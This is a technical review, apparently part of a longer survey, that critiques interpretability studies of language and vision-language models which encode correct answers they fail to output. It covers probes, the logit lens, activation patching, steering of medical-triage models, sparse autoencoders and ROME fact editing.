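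In this study, the researchers intervened by copying the outputs of single late layers from successful runs, where the filler was random, into failing runs, where the filler repeated the competing word. Copying the outputs of some late attention layers closed up to 36% of the gap between the two runs. Copying the last MLP's output widened the gap by about 20% in two of the three models. The researchers conclude that late MLPs corrupt the right answer.

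If copying the last MLP's output from the successful run into the failing one makes matters worse, that is evidence against blaming this MLP for the difference between the runs. It means the MLP opposed the right word more in the successful run than in the failing one. A counterweight would do this, since its opposition grows with the main signal.

The researchers also restated the right value in the prompt every 128 tokens. In one setting this raised the score of Qwen2.5 3B from 0 to 399 out of 400. Distance from the evidence clearly matters, but changing the prompt changes the input to every stage, so this test can't single out one stage. The paper describes two useful controls, restating something irrelevant and restating the wrong value, but gives results for neither.

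*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Eight models gave the "Yes" or "No" that the premises support in 35% to 53% of cases, roughly what guessing would achieve. A linear probe recovered that answer at least 97% of the time, but the logit lens scored only 50% to 58% on the same models' internal states, a much larger gap between the two methods than in PopQA. A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that the right answer was missing.

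Ding and Zhang intervened in three ways on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each time at layer 27. First, they removed the main direction in which the model's internal states differ between paired ordinary questions that swap cause and effect. This erased 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions, while removing a random direction erased almost none. The output therefore depends on that direction, at least for ordinary questions. Second, they shifted the state along the same direction, which changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

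Third, they replaced the whole state at the last position with one from an ordinary question that the model had answered correctly. This fixed 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 for a random donor. They take this as evidence that the donor's state carries enough information to correct the answer. But they made the replacement at layer 27, the model's last, so the model has to give the donor's answer, as with Rana's patch at that layer. The 24 successes are the cases where the donor's "Yes" or "No" was also the right answer to the question the model had got wrong.

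The probe's 97% is also less reliable than it looks because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, the label it learned is partly confounded with the format of the question. When they fitted a probe to one wording and tested it on others, it averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how the question is phrased, which it could do equally well whether or not the model had worked out the answer.

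## Vision-language models that encode what they do not say

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Most open ones have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A projection, often a two-layer network, converts these vectors into the format a language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, followed by the question, and generates an answer. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, turns each image into 576 visual tokens.

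If a vision-language model calls a red traffic light green, the encoder may have failed to register the colour, or the language model may have failed to use it. Several recent studies attribute such errors to the language model, because researchers can still decode the right answer, or the evidence for it, from the visual tokens. This elimination argument has an advantage over text-only versions because a probe on the visual tokens can't pick up hints from the question's wording. Those tokens come before the question and can't depend on it.

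### Different pictures, nearly the same vector

An unchanged signal can also be evidence that the component producing it is at fault. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looked for pictures that differ visibly but have nearly the same vector in CLIP. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together to match pictures with captions. LLaVA-1.5 and many other models use its image encoder. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs whose cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

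They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both pictures, so random guessing would score 25%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher than that.

If two inputs have different right answers, a signal that should change with the answer but doesn't may be the source of the failure, like the internal value in the stuck-signal network. The case is stronger if the signal is a complete cut and is exactly equal for both inputs. The later stages must then give the same answer to both, so at least one answer is wrong however well those stages work.

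CLIP's vectors meet neither condition. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, and the similarity can be higher when the vectors share a large component that has nothing to do with the question. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the first number represents "dog on a lawn" and the second represents the direction the dog faces, a later stage could easily distinguish the two vectors by the sign of the second number.

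Tong and colleagues compared the single vectors that CLIP uses to summarize each image, but LLaVA receives the patch vectors instead, so the vectors they compared are also not a complete cut. Li, Koh and Du (2024) make this objection in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* and test it by comparing CLIP with three vision-language models that use the same image encoder with the same frozen weights. In one test, the model has to match two pictures with their captions, and the pictures differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another.

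| Model | Left or right, both pictures correct | Tong and colleagues' pairs, both correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.2% | 36.0% |
| Phi-3-V 3.8B | 95.1% | 30.7% |
| LLaMA-3-V 8B | 96.1% | 50.0% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

In the left-or-right test, CLIP matched 49.0% of single pictures to the correct caption but got both pictures right in only 1.9% of pairs. It must therefore have chosen the same caption for both pictures about 94% of the time, even though the patch vectors from the same encoder contain the answer. Li and colleagues also retrained LLaVA with only the summary vector as input, and it scored 8.7% on these pairs, against 68.9% for a comparable retrained version.

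For left and right, the fault is not in the encoder as a whole. The pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?* are less clear. LLaMA-3-V got half of them right, so the patch vectors probably hold the evidence for many of these pairs, but they may not hold it for the rest. Tong and colleagues also sorted their questions into nine kinds of visual detail, such as orientation and counting. The kinds that were hard for CLIP tended to be hard for LLaVA-1.5 too, with a correlation above 0.7. A weak encoder would produce this pattern, but so would a few kinds of detail that are hard for any model.

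The available repairs don't show whether CLIP causes the failure. Mixing DINOv2's vectors into LLaVA's input improved its answers on these pairs, which suggests that CLIP is the cause. But Li and colleagues got about the same gain, 6%, by changing only how LLaVA picks its output words.

Researchers can apply the same rule to a model's answers. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models give the same answer about a visual illusion even after an edit to the picture changes the visual evidence. A model that has memorized the textbook answer to a famous illusion would do this, and it would seem to perceive the unedited picture correctly. An unchanged answer shows that there is a fault somewhere between the image and the output, but not where. The paper lists possible causes in the visual representation, the language model and the connection between them.

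### Evidence that survives to the late layers

The argument that the language model is at fault starts from how much information can be read directly from the encoder. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested four vision-language models, each joining a different frozen encoder to the same language model. In a typical task, the first picture has a dot marking a point, the second has four lettered dots, and the model must choose the lettered dot that marks the matching point. To read an answer directly from the encoder, they compared the patch vector at the dot in the first picture with the vectors at the four lettered dots and chose the most similar one. They also gave the full model a blank image to see how well it could guess.

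The results for DINOv2 were as follows. Random guessing would achieve 25% on the two matching tasks and 50% on the other two.

| Task | Read from the encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point between two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match a part between two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Choose the closer of two objects | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
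| Choose the painting in the same style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

On the matching tasks, the full model did slightly worse with the picture than without it. Fu and colleagues then repeated the direct readout after the projection and in the language model's layers, and its accuracy generally did not drop much. They conclude that the language model has the visual information but fails to use it.

For two tasks, the readout got much worse at the last layer. This drop is harmless because no attention heads remain after that layer to carry information from the image positions to the answer.

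A more serious problem is that the readout does part of the task itself, because it is given the locations of all five dots and makes the comparison. The language model has to find the dots and their letters in the picture, bring the information about them together and then compare it. Two patch vectors can stay intact through every layer even if the network never computes that they match. Brauer and colleagues found something similar with sums, where both numbers were still readable in failing runs but their total was missing. The readout results are good evidence that the ingredients of the answer reach the language model, but "fails to use them" could mean that it never finds the dots, never brings the vectors together or compares them badly.

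Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the projection and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable weights each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks, and its attention to the dots and letters increased afterwards, most visibly in layers 4 to 6. Much of the difficulty may therefore have been finding the dots. These results suggest that the language model was at fault, but they don't prove it, because the language model could also have learned to compensate for a poor projection.

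### Bounds for an imperfect probe

These are averages over whole tasks. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, classify errors one by one. They used about 6,000 photographs with labelled objects and asked two models for the colour, material or shape of one object, with the possible answers listed in the question. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the visual tokens contained evidence for the right one. They classified the error as a utilization failure if the evidence was there and a representation failure if it was not.

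Their probe applies the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's outline. If the object is a yellow car, the probe calculates, at each layer, the share of competing colour words that rank below "yellow", and a small classifier combines these shares into one result. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself, and both results must be positive. The combined probe scored 0.95 at telling true labels from false ones in LLaVA-1.6 and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-VL, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

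It found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. But the probe can miss evidence that is there, especially if it isn't in a form the lens can read, and it can report evidence that isn't there. Veikherman and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the true share of utilization failures. They edit each picture in two ways that leave the right answer the same. One adds noise to the object, which weakens the evidence, and the other blurs everything around the object, which makes it stand out. With all rates taken over the model's original errors, the bounds are

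lower bound = 1 − (share with no evidence found) / (share with no evidence found after adding noise)

upper bound = (share with evidence found) / (share with evidence found after blurring the surroundings)

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the probe finds no evidence in 16 of them. With noise, it finds none in 70. If the probe also finds none in at least 70% of the errors where the evidence is truly missing, there can be at most 23 such errors (16/0.7). At least 77 of the errors are then utilization failures.

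A similar calculation gives the upper bound. Suppose the probe finds evidence in 84 of the errors, and in 89 after blurring. If *y* errors truly contain the evidence and the probe detects at least 89% of them, then 0.89*y* is at most 84, so *y* is at most 94.

The published lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For LLaVA, the figure implies that the probe came up empty in about 69% of the noisy pictures, since 1 − 0.156 / 0.69 is about 0.775. (The noise experiment starts from a detection rate of 86.5% on unedited pictures instead of 84.4%, so the bound could be off by a few points.)

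The lower bound assumes that the probe detects no evidence at least as often when the evidence is missing as when noise has only weakened it. Nobody can check this directly, but it seems reasonable because the object remains recognizable under the noise, so some of the evidence presumably survives. The noise level is also a cautious choice. With much heavier noise, the probe detected no evidence in 89.6% of cases, which would raise the lower bound to about 83%.

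But noise hides everything about an object at once. In an ordinary error, the encoder might register a banana but not its colour, and the banana's visual tokens might still favour "yellow" because most bananas are yellow. The probe would then report evidence of a colour that the encoder had missed. Noise that obscures the banana also removes this cue, so the probe may find no evidence more often in noisy pictures than in ordinary ones where the evidence is missing. If the rate for ordinary pictures were 40% instead of 69%, the lower bound for LLaVA would fall to 61%, and at 20% it would fall to 22%. However, models probably make more mistakes about objects with unusual colours, where this cue would point away from the right answer.

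Some of the errors may be reasonable answers. To get a short list of answers, Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's labels, and "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" both became "triangular". A model that has to choose between round, square, curved, triangular and curly for an eight-sided sign could reasonably choose "round", which would be marked wrong. A probe trained on the same labels might well find evidence for "triangular", and the model's answer would then be classified as a utilization failure.

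There is also no comparison with successful runs, because the detection rates cover only errors. If the probe found evidence in 99% of right answers, missing evidence would be about sixteen times as common in LLaVA's errors, and a poor encoder would be a major cause of failure. If the probe found evidence in about 84% of right answers, the same rate as in errors, the encoder would look much less important. The finding that most errors contain the evidence is compatible with either case.

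### Turning up the attention

To test whether the models could make better use of the evidence, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the question to the object. In every layer and head, they added 2 to the score from each question token to each visual token inside the object's outline, before the scores become attention weights. This multiplies the attention to the object by about 7.4 relative to everything else. The change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of those in which it hadn't. It also made just under 5% of the originally correct answers wrong.

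The twofold difference fits with the probe telling the two kinds of failure apart, but errors with detectable evidence may just involve larger or clearer objects, which would be easier to correct by almost any means. Comparing objects of the same size, or turning up the attention to a random part of the picture, would help rule this out. The intervention also gives the model information it didn't have, since the outline comes from the dataset's human labels. If the model had been attending to the wrong car, for example, the outline would redirect it to the right one. About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so a lack of attention to the object is at most part of the explanation.

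Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, use the model's own attention instead of labels. They found that deeper layers attend to the relevant part of the picture even when the answer is wrong, so attending to the right place isn't enough to get the answer right. As with Rana's forbidden words, the same attention weight can deliver different information in failing and succeeding runs. Masking the image to highlight the relevant part improved accuracy in four model families without any training.

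### A donor that carries the wrong answer

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, used patching to test whether the decodable answer affects the output. The main questions come from the POPE benchmark and are about whether an object is present, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Zhang collected 200 wrong answers from each of three models and applied the logit lens at the end of the question. The right answer counted as encoded if it ranked first at any layer in a chosen middle range. It was encoded in 74.5% of the errors in LLaVA-1.5, 91.0% in Qwen2.5-VL and 68.5% in InternVL3.

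Zhang then copied residual-stream states from successful runs into failing ones, one layer and position at a time. This almost never corrected the answer. Even the best layer and position corrected only 0 of 50 answers for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen and 1 of 50 for InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer correlates with the failure but does not drive the output.

The choice of donor runs undermines this conclusion. Zhang accepted a donor only if its right answer differed from that of the failing run, so that a correction could not simply be the donor's answer carried over. With yes/no questions, this rule leaves no correction to find, because every donor gives the same answer as the failing run. If the picture contains a chair and the model wrongly says "no", the donor must be a run whose right answer is "no", and because the model got the donor right, it said "no" there too.

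| Donor's right answer | Result if later layers use the copied state | Result if they ignore it | Allowed by Zhang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | "no" | "no" | yes |
| "yes" | "yes" | "no" | no |

Zhang counted a patch as successful only if the answer changed to "yes". With the allowed donors, we should expect a success rate near zero whether the copied state controls the answer completely or has no effect. Patching from the excluded donors would show whether later layers respond to the state, but it wouldn't show that the failing run's own "yes" had any effect, because a donor's "yes" may be stronger or take a different form.

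Three other tests would make better use of the allowed donors. Copying a "no" state into a successful run that answers "yes" should change the answer if the state matters. In the failing run, the researcher could measure the margin between "no" and "yes" instead of checking only whether the answer changes. If the encoded "yes" was pushing the model toward the right answer, but too weakly to produce it, replacing it with "no" should widen the margin in favor of "no". The researcher could also use questions with more than two possible answers. Suppose the light is red but the model says "green". If copying in the state from a run with a blue light changes the answer to "blue", then later layers use the copied state.

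One of the three positions that Zhang patched was the first token of the prompt, which comes before the picture and the question. Its state is the same in every run that uses the same prompt format, so copying it from any donor changes nothing and could not have given a positive result.

Zhang also patched attention heads individually and reports 12,600 patched runs on Qwen with no corrected answers. The stated design of 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs of runs would give 100,800. Elsewhere, the paper gives the range for Qwen as layers 10 to 21, which is only 12 layers and would give 57,600. The appendix, however, mentions one corrected answer. It's unclear how many runs there were, but more runs wouldn't make the result more convincing, because the test can't detect the effect.

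In InternVL3, patching one head in layer 20 corrected 13 of 50 answers, which Zhang takes as a sign that the method can find heads that matter. But every donor carried the wrong answer, so these corrections moved the answers away from the donor's, which looks more like the effect of disturbing the head than of transferring information through it. In a second sample, patching the head corrected 16 of 50 answers, random noise of the same size corrected 7, and setting the head's output to zero corrected 5. Patching a neighbouring head in the same layer corrected none, so this head seems to affect the answer somehow.

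### A reading that is right only when the answer is "yes"

Finding an encoded answer in 68% to 91% of errors is also weaker evidence than it appears. When a model wrongly said "no", the middle layers favoured "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases, but when it wrongly said "yes", they favoured "no" in under 5%. A reading that nearly always favoured "yes", whatever the picture contained, would produce this pattern.

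In LLaVA, 148 of the 200 errors (74%) were wrong "no" answers, and the right answer was encoded in almost the same share of errors, 74.5%. The middle-layer reading apparently stays at "yes" when it should follow the right answer, so by the rule that implicated CLIP, it is a poor candidate for something the model knows. Checking the middle layers on questions that the model correctly answered "no" would show whether the reading can ever be "no".

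The counts for InternVL3 don't fit the headline figure of 68.5%. Zhang assigned 100 of the model's 200 errors to a category for runs with no encoded answer, so at most 50% could have encoded the answer.

One of Zhang's repairs supports the same conclusion. Adding LLaVA's layer-12 reading to its final scores corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers in which "yes" was encoded, 6 of 7 in which it wasn't, and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. Adding a fixed bonus to the score for "yes" might have the same effect, and would make a good control. Zhang doesn't claim that the repair raises overall accuracy, and reports that applying a single intervention to the whole benchmark doesn't raise it.

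### Why evidence might go unused

Even if many errors occur when the evidence is present, that doesn't explain why the language model fails to use it. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, propose that models compare visual details by turning them into words, and fail when no word fits. They repeated the task of matching dots between pictures, but tested points with a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, separately from points without one, such as the joint between two frame tubes. They also made a version with drawn shapes, using both familiar ones, like stars and circles, and random squiggles. The results here are for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

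| What the model has to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Read from the visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed parts | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

The model's best answers come within 3.3 points of the direct readout for named parts, but the gap grows to 13.7 points for unnamed parts. The readout is also 7 points worse for unnamed parts, so the visual information is not fully preserved, and a poorer representation may account for some of the 17-point fall in the model's best score. With squiggles, reasoning in words lowers accuracy by 19 points, apparently because the model invents descriptions that don't fit.

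Shahgir and colleagues then taught models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes, which closed much of the gap. Because a made-up name adds no visual information, this is good evidence for their explanation. But training directly on the matching task worked even better, even though it made the models' internal states *less* distinguishable in terms of words. Names are evidently one way for models to use visual details, but models can also learn to compare those details without names.

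A lack of words can't explain the errors in *Encoded but Unused*. Colours, materials and simple shapes all have names, and the paper's probe detects evidence only when the visual tokens already favour the right word. If the model says "green" while "red" is readable from the visual tokens at the traffic light, the failure must occur after the model has linked the light to the word "red".

That step may be selecting what the question asks for. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA into an encoder that produces a single vector for an image, and trained it to match images with captions. It got 95.1% of the left-or-right pairs correct when the prompt included a question about the picture, but 0% when the prompt only asked it to represent the image. The image encoder and its patch vectors were the same in both cases, so the question evidently determines which details reach the final vector.

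Another possible reason is that images and text represent the same fact in forms that don't match. Li and colleagues cite work from 2025 that finds this problem in CLIP. Suppose one picture shows a dog to the left of a table and another shows it to the right. Their vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), and the vectors for their captions are (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). A probe can read the dog's position from the third number of a picture's vector or the second number of a caption's. But CLIP compares a picture with a caption by multiplying the numbers in matching positions, adding the results and adjusting for the vectors' lengths. The sum is 1 for all four pairs, and the vectors are equally long, so both captions score the same for either picture. Swapping the last two numbers in either encoder's vectors would give each picture its highest score with the correct caption.

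A mismatch could also be one of timing. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues note that many vision-language models are worse at recalling facts than the language models inside them. They treat answering a factual question about a picture as two steps, identifying what the picture shows and then recalling the fact. Text gives the model the name from the first layer, but with an image the model has to work out who or what is shown. As the title suggests, it may do so too late to use the layers that store the fact. Biran and colleagues proposed the same explanation for questions like the one about the performer of "Imagine".

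## Missed medical emergencies and edited facts: locating a signal and repairing an error

If a model contains the right answer but doesn't give it, changing its internal state might correct the mistake. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on medical triage. They gave models 400 patient messages and asked whether each one needed action. Of these, 144 contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. Qwen 2.5 7B, the model used in most of their experiments, detected 65 of the hazards and missed 79.

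A linear probe on the model's internal states did far better, separating hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous message scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5.

Basu and colleagues subtract the model's detection rate of 45.1% from the probe's AUROC of 98.2% and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. These are different measures, because a detection rate depends on how readily the model raises an alarm and AUROC doesn't. In accuracy over all 400 messages, the probe scores 96% and the model 70%. This 26-point gap is still large, and one could conclude from it that the model recognizes the hazards but fails to act on them.

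### What the source of a message gives away

The messages came from two sources. A physician invented half of them, and the other half were real messages from Medicaid patients.

| Source | Hazardous | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real | 12 | 188 |

Suppose a classifier knows nothing about medicine and gives every invented message a score of 1 and every real one a score of 0. In a random pair of one hazardous and one benign message, the hazardous one is invented and the benign one real with probability 132/144 × 188/256 = 0.673, and the classifier ranks these pairs correctly. In another 0.305 of pairs both messages have the same source, which makes a tie. The AUROC is therefore

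0.673 + 0.305 / 2 ≈ 0.83

This classifier would also classify 80% of the messages correctly, ten percentage points more than Qwen. Invented messages probably differ from real ones in style and length, so a probe could easily tell them apart. Basu and colleagues report only the probe's combined score for both sources.

The source can't account for the whole result, though. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe misorders about 660 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazardous and a benign message. In 8,976 pairs, both messages are invented. Even if all the errors fell there, the AUROC among invented messages would still be about 0.93. Only 2,256 pairs consist of two real messages, and if all the errors fell among those, their AUROC could be as low as about 0.71. These estimates treat the score as a single ranking of all 400 messages, although it comes from cross-validation. So the probe distinguishes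 invented hazards from invented benign messages, but there is much less evidence that it works on real ones.

It is also doubtful that the probe detects something the model has computed. The AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, the lowest layer tested. The words of a message may be nearly enough to classify it, in which case the probe would do well even if the model had no representation of danger. A classifier trained on word counts alone would be a useful comparison.

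### Hazards that only seem missed

The count of 79 misses may be too high. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as detected if the response contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". But their prompt presents the message as shared by a care coordinator, so the natural advice is to contact the patient's doctor, which doesn't match the list. With a more flexible list, the model detected 105 hazards and missed 39. The original list also has no phrase for dealing with a privacy problem, although 21 of the hazards were about privacy. The model's responses were randomly sampled, so a few misses may also be due to chance.

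The elimination argument also needs the signal to be the same in detected and missed hazards, and here it probably wasn't. At layer 23, Basu and colleagues subtracted the average state for missed hazards from the average state for detected ones, and the resulting direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.814. That figure is probably inflated because they computed the direction from the same 144 messages they tested it on. With 3,584 numbers in each state, some direction will separate almost any two small groups.

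The logit lens gives better evidence because it involves no fitting. Basu and colleagues tracked how highly the lens ranked six words, including "911" and "emergency". The average ranks for detected and missed hazards differed by 1.39 standard deviations at layer 22 and by nearly as much at the last layer.

A probe can have a nearly perfect AUROC even when the hazard signal is weaker for missed hazards than for detected ones. Suppose the signal is 1 for benign messages, 3 for missed hazards and 8 for detected hazards, and the model raises an alarm when it exceeds 5. A probe would rank every hazard above every benign message, so its AUROC would be 1. But the signal for missed hazards is still weak, and the cause could be in any earlier layer.

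### Four attempts at repair

Basu and colleagues tried four ways to correct the misses. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named concepts that a researcher can turn up or down. The table gives the best result for each method, with random controls where they exist.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
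|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard features of a sparse autoencoder to their average for detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: the same with random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add the detected-minus-missed direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
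| Qwen: add the detected-minus-missed direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a random direction at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

In Steerling, the hazard concepts were about equally active for detected hazards (0.053) and missed ones (0.051). But there is little evidence that the model uses these concepts at all, since switching off random concepts changed at least as many answers as switching off the hazard concepts. The similar activity is therefore not enough to rule out the concept layer and place the failure in a later stage.

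The paper calls the change at layer 22 activation patching, but this change adds an average difference instead of copying a state from a donor run, so it is nearly the same method as the one at layer 23. At strength 1, both methods lost as many detections as they gained, and so did adding a random direction. At strength 5, the random direction did harm while the detected-minus-missed direction helped, so the choice of direction seems to matter. There was no random control at strength 10 because computing time ran out.

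Even the 19 corrections are hard to interpret, because the counts cover only hazards. A model that answered every message with "call your doctor" would correct all 79 misses and lose no detections. The direction points toward runs whose responses contained a listed phrase, so adding it may just make the model use those phrases more often. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the steered model raised an alarm over the 256 benign messages, which the paper doesn't report.

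None of these experiments tested the signal the probe reads, either. The probe averaged over all input positions, while the steering at layers 22 and 23 changed only the last one. The steering direction also had a cosine similarity of just 0.50 with the direction from benign to hazardous messages.

A more direct test would use pairs of messages that differ only in the hazard. For example, both messages could describe a patient starting amoxicillin, with only one of the patients allergic to penicillin. Researchers could then copy the model's internal states at the words about the allergy into the run without the allergy. If the model then raised an alarm, those states would evidently affect the answer.

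### Why 3,695 features did nothing

The sparse autoencoder had 16,384 features, and 3,695 of them differed significantly between hazardous and benign messages. Setting the top 20 features to their average level for detected hazards changed nothing, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. That is possible, but they may also have picked the wrong features, because a feature that responds to the style of the invented messages would pass their test for a hazard feature. The autoencoder also had little training data, only about four tokens per feature.

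Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that selecting features by what activates them is a poor way to choose features for steering. They gave each feature an input score, for how well it matches the words that activate it, and an output score, for how much amplifying it promotes the words it is supposed to represent. Few features scored high on both. Amplifying a feature for the word "primary" made a Gemma 2 model repeat "school", while amplifying a feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

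Keeping only features with high output scores raised a measure of steering success from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, and the triage study used a middle layer (14 of 28). *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that picking the features with the strongest statistical association, as Basu and colleagues did, does not give the best possible steering.

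Still, a result of exactly zero is suspicious when it holds even for the random features. An autoencoder replaces the model's state with an imperfect copy, which would normally change at least a few borderline answers. The intervention may never have reached the model. Checking whether it changed the next-token probabilities would settle this quickly.

### Editing a fact away from where tracing finds it

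Research on factual knowledge had already shown that finding a signal does not guarantee success in repairing an error. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching for locating facts. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original values at one position and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovers.

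On average, the effects were large in the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues believed the model stores facts in these MLPs, and designed ROME, an editing method that changes a fact by altering the weights of one of them.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact helps in choosing where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly, and used ROME at nine layers to replace each fact with a false one. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative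 (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

They then used regression to predict each edit's score, first from the layer alone, then from the layer and the tracing effect. The table shows R², the share of the variation in scores that each regression explains, for four of their twenty combinations of task and method.

| Task | Editing method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
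| Insert a false fact | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Erase a fact | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Strengthen a known fact | fine-tuning five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Produce a fact from a noised subject | fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The task in the last row has the largest gain of all twenty, at 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues designed it to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with the same noisy input and the same target answer.

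The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the choice of layer matters mainly because the last one works badly. So many scores were nearly perfect that tracing also had little variation left to predict. But this can't explain the other results. When the task was to strengthen a known fact, the choice of layer explained less than half of the variation, and tracing explained only about one percentage point more.

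Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where the model's internal states carry a fact, while editing depends on where a change can alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override information from others.

ROME's formula makes this easy to see. The last matrix in an MLP, *W*, converts a vector *k*, which identifies the subject, into an output *Wk*. ROME searches for an output *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer, and then adds to *W* the matrix

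Δ = (*v*\* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*)

where *u* is a vector chosen to limit the effect on other subjects. Multiplying Δ by *k* gives *v*\* − *Wk*, so the edited matrix converts *k* into exactly *v*\*. The old output cancels. If *Wk* were a single number, say 2, and *v*\* were 5, the edit would add 3. If the layer had contributed nothing about the subject, the edit would add 5 and the result would be the same. The method needs a layer that can influence the answer, whether or not that layer stored the old fact.

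*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching along a single direction is approximately equivalent to making a ROME-style edit. An edit can therefore work by activating a normally dormant pathway, as the patch on the three-unit network did.

In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, "South" became the logit lens's top token at layer 42. Afterwards, "Germany" was already the top token by layer 24. This is only one fact, but the new answer evidently develops differently from the old one.

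### When tracing does predict edits

Later work suggests that tracing can help find a good region of a model to edit, even if it doesn't help with individual facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that write by filling in masked tokens. Averaged over facts, the rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in later layers after the tracing effects had declined.

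Choosing a separate layer for each fact may not be worth the effort. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts in GPT-2 XL. Editing each fact at its own best layer had a success rate of 100% on one benchmark and 89.0% on a harder one, compared with 99.9% and 82.6% for editing every fact at one fixed layer. Editing at a layer chosen by tracing had a success rate of 68.9% on the harder benchmark. In their experiments, tracing beat choosing a layer at random, but a gradient-based method usually did better than both.

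Tracing results for a single fact may also be unstable. When Benz and colleagues worded a prompt about the Eiffel Tower three ways, tracing pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. If a change of wording can move the result this far, tracing is unlikely to identify a reliable layer for an individual fact.

### How much a successful repair says

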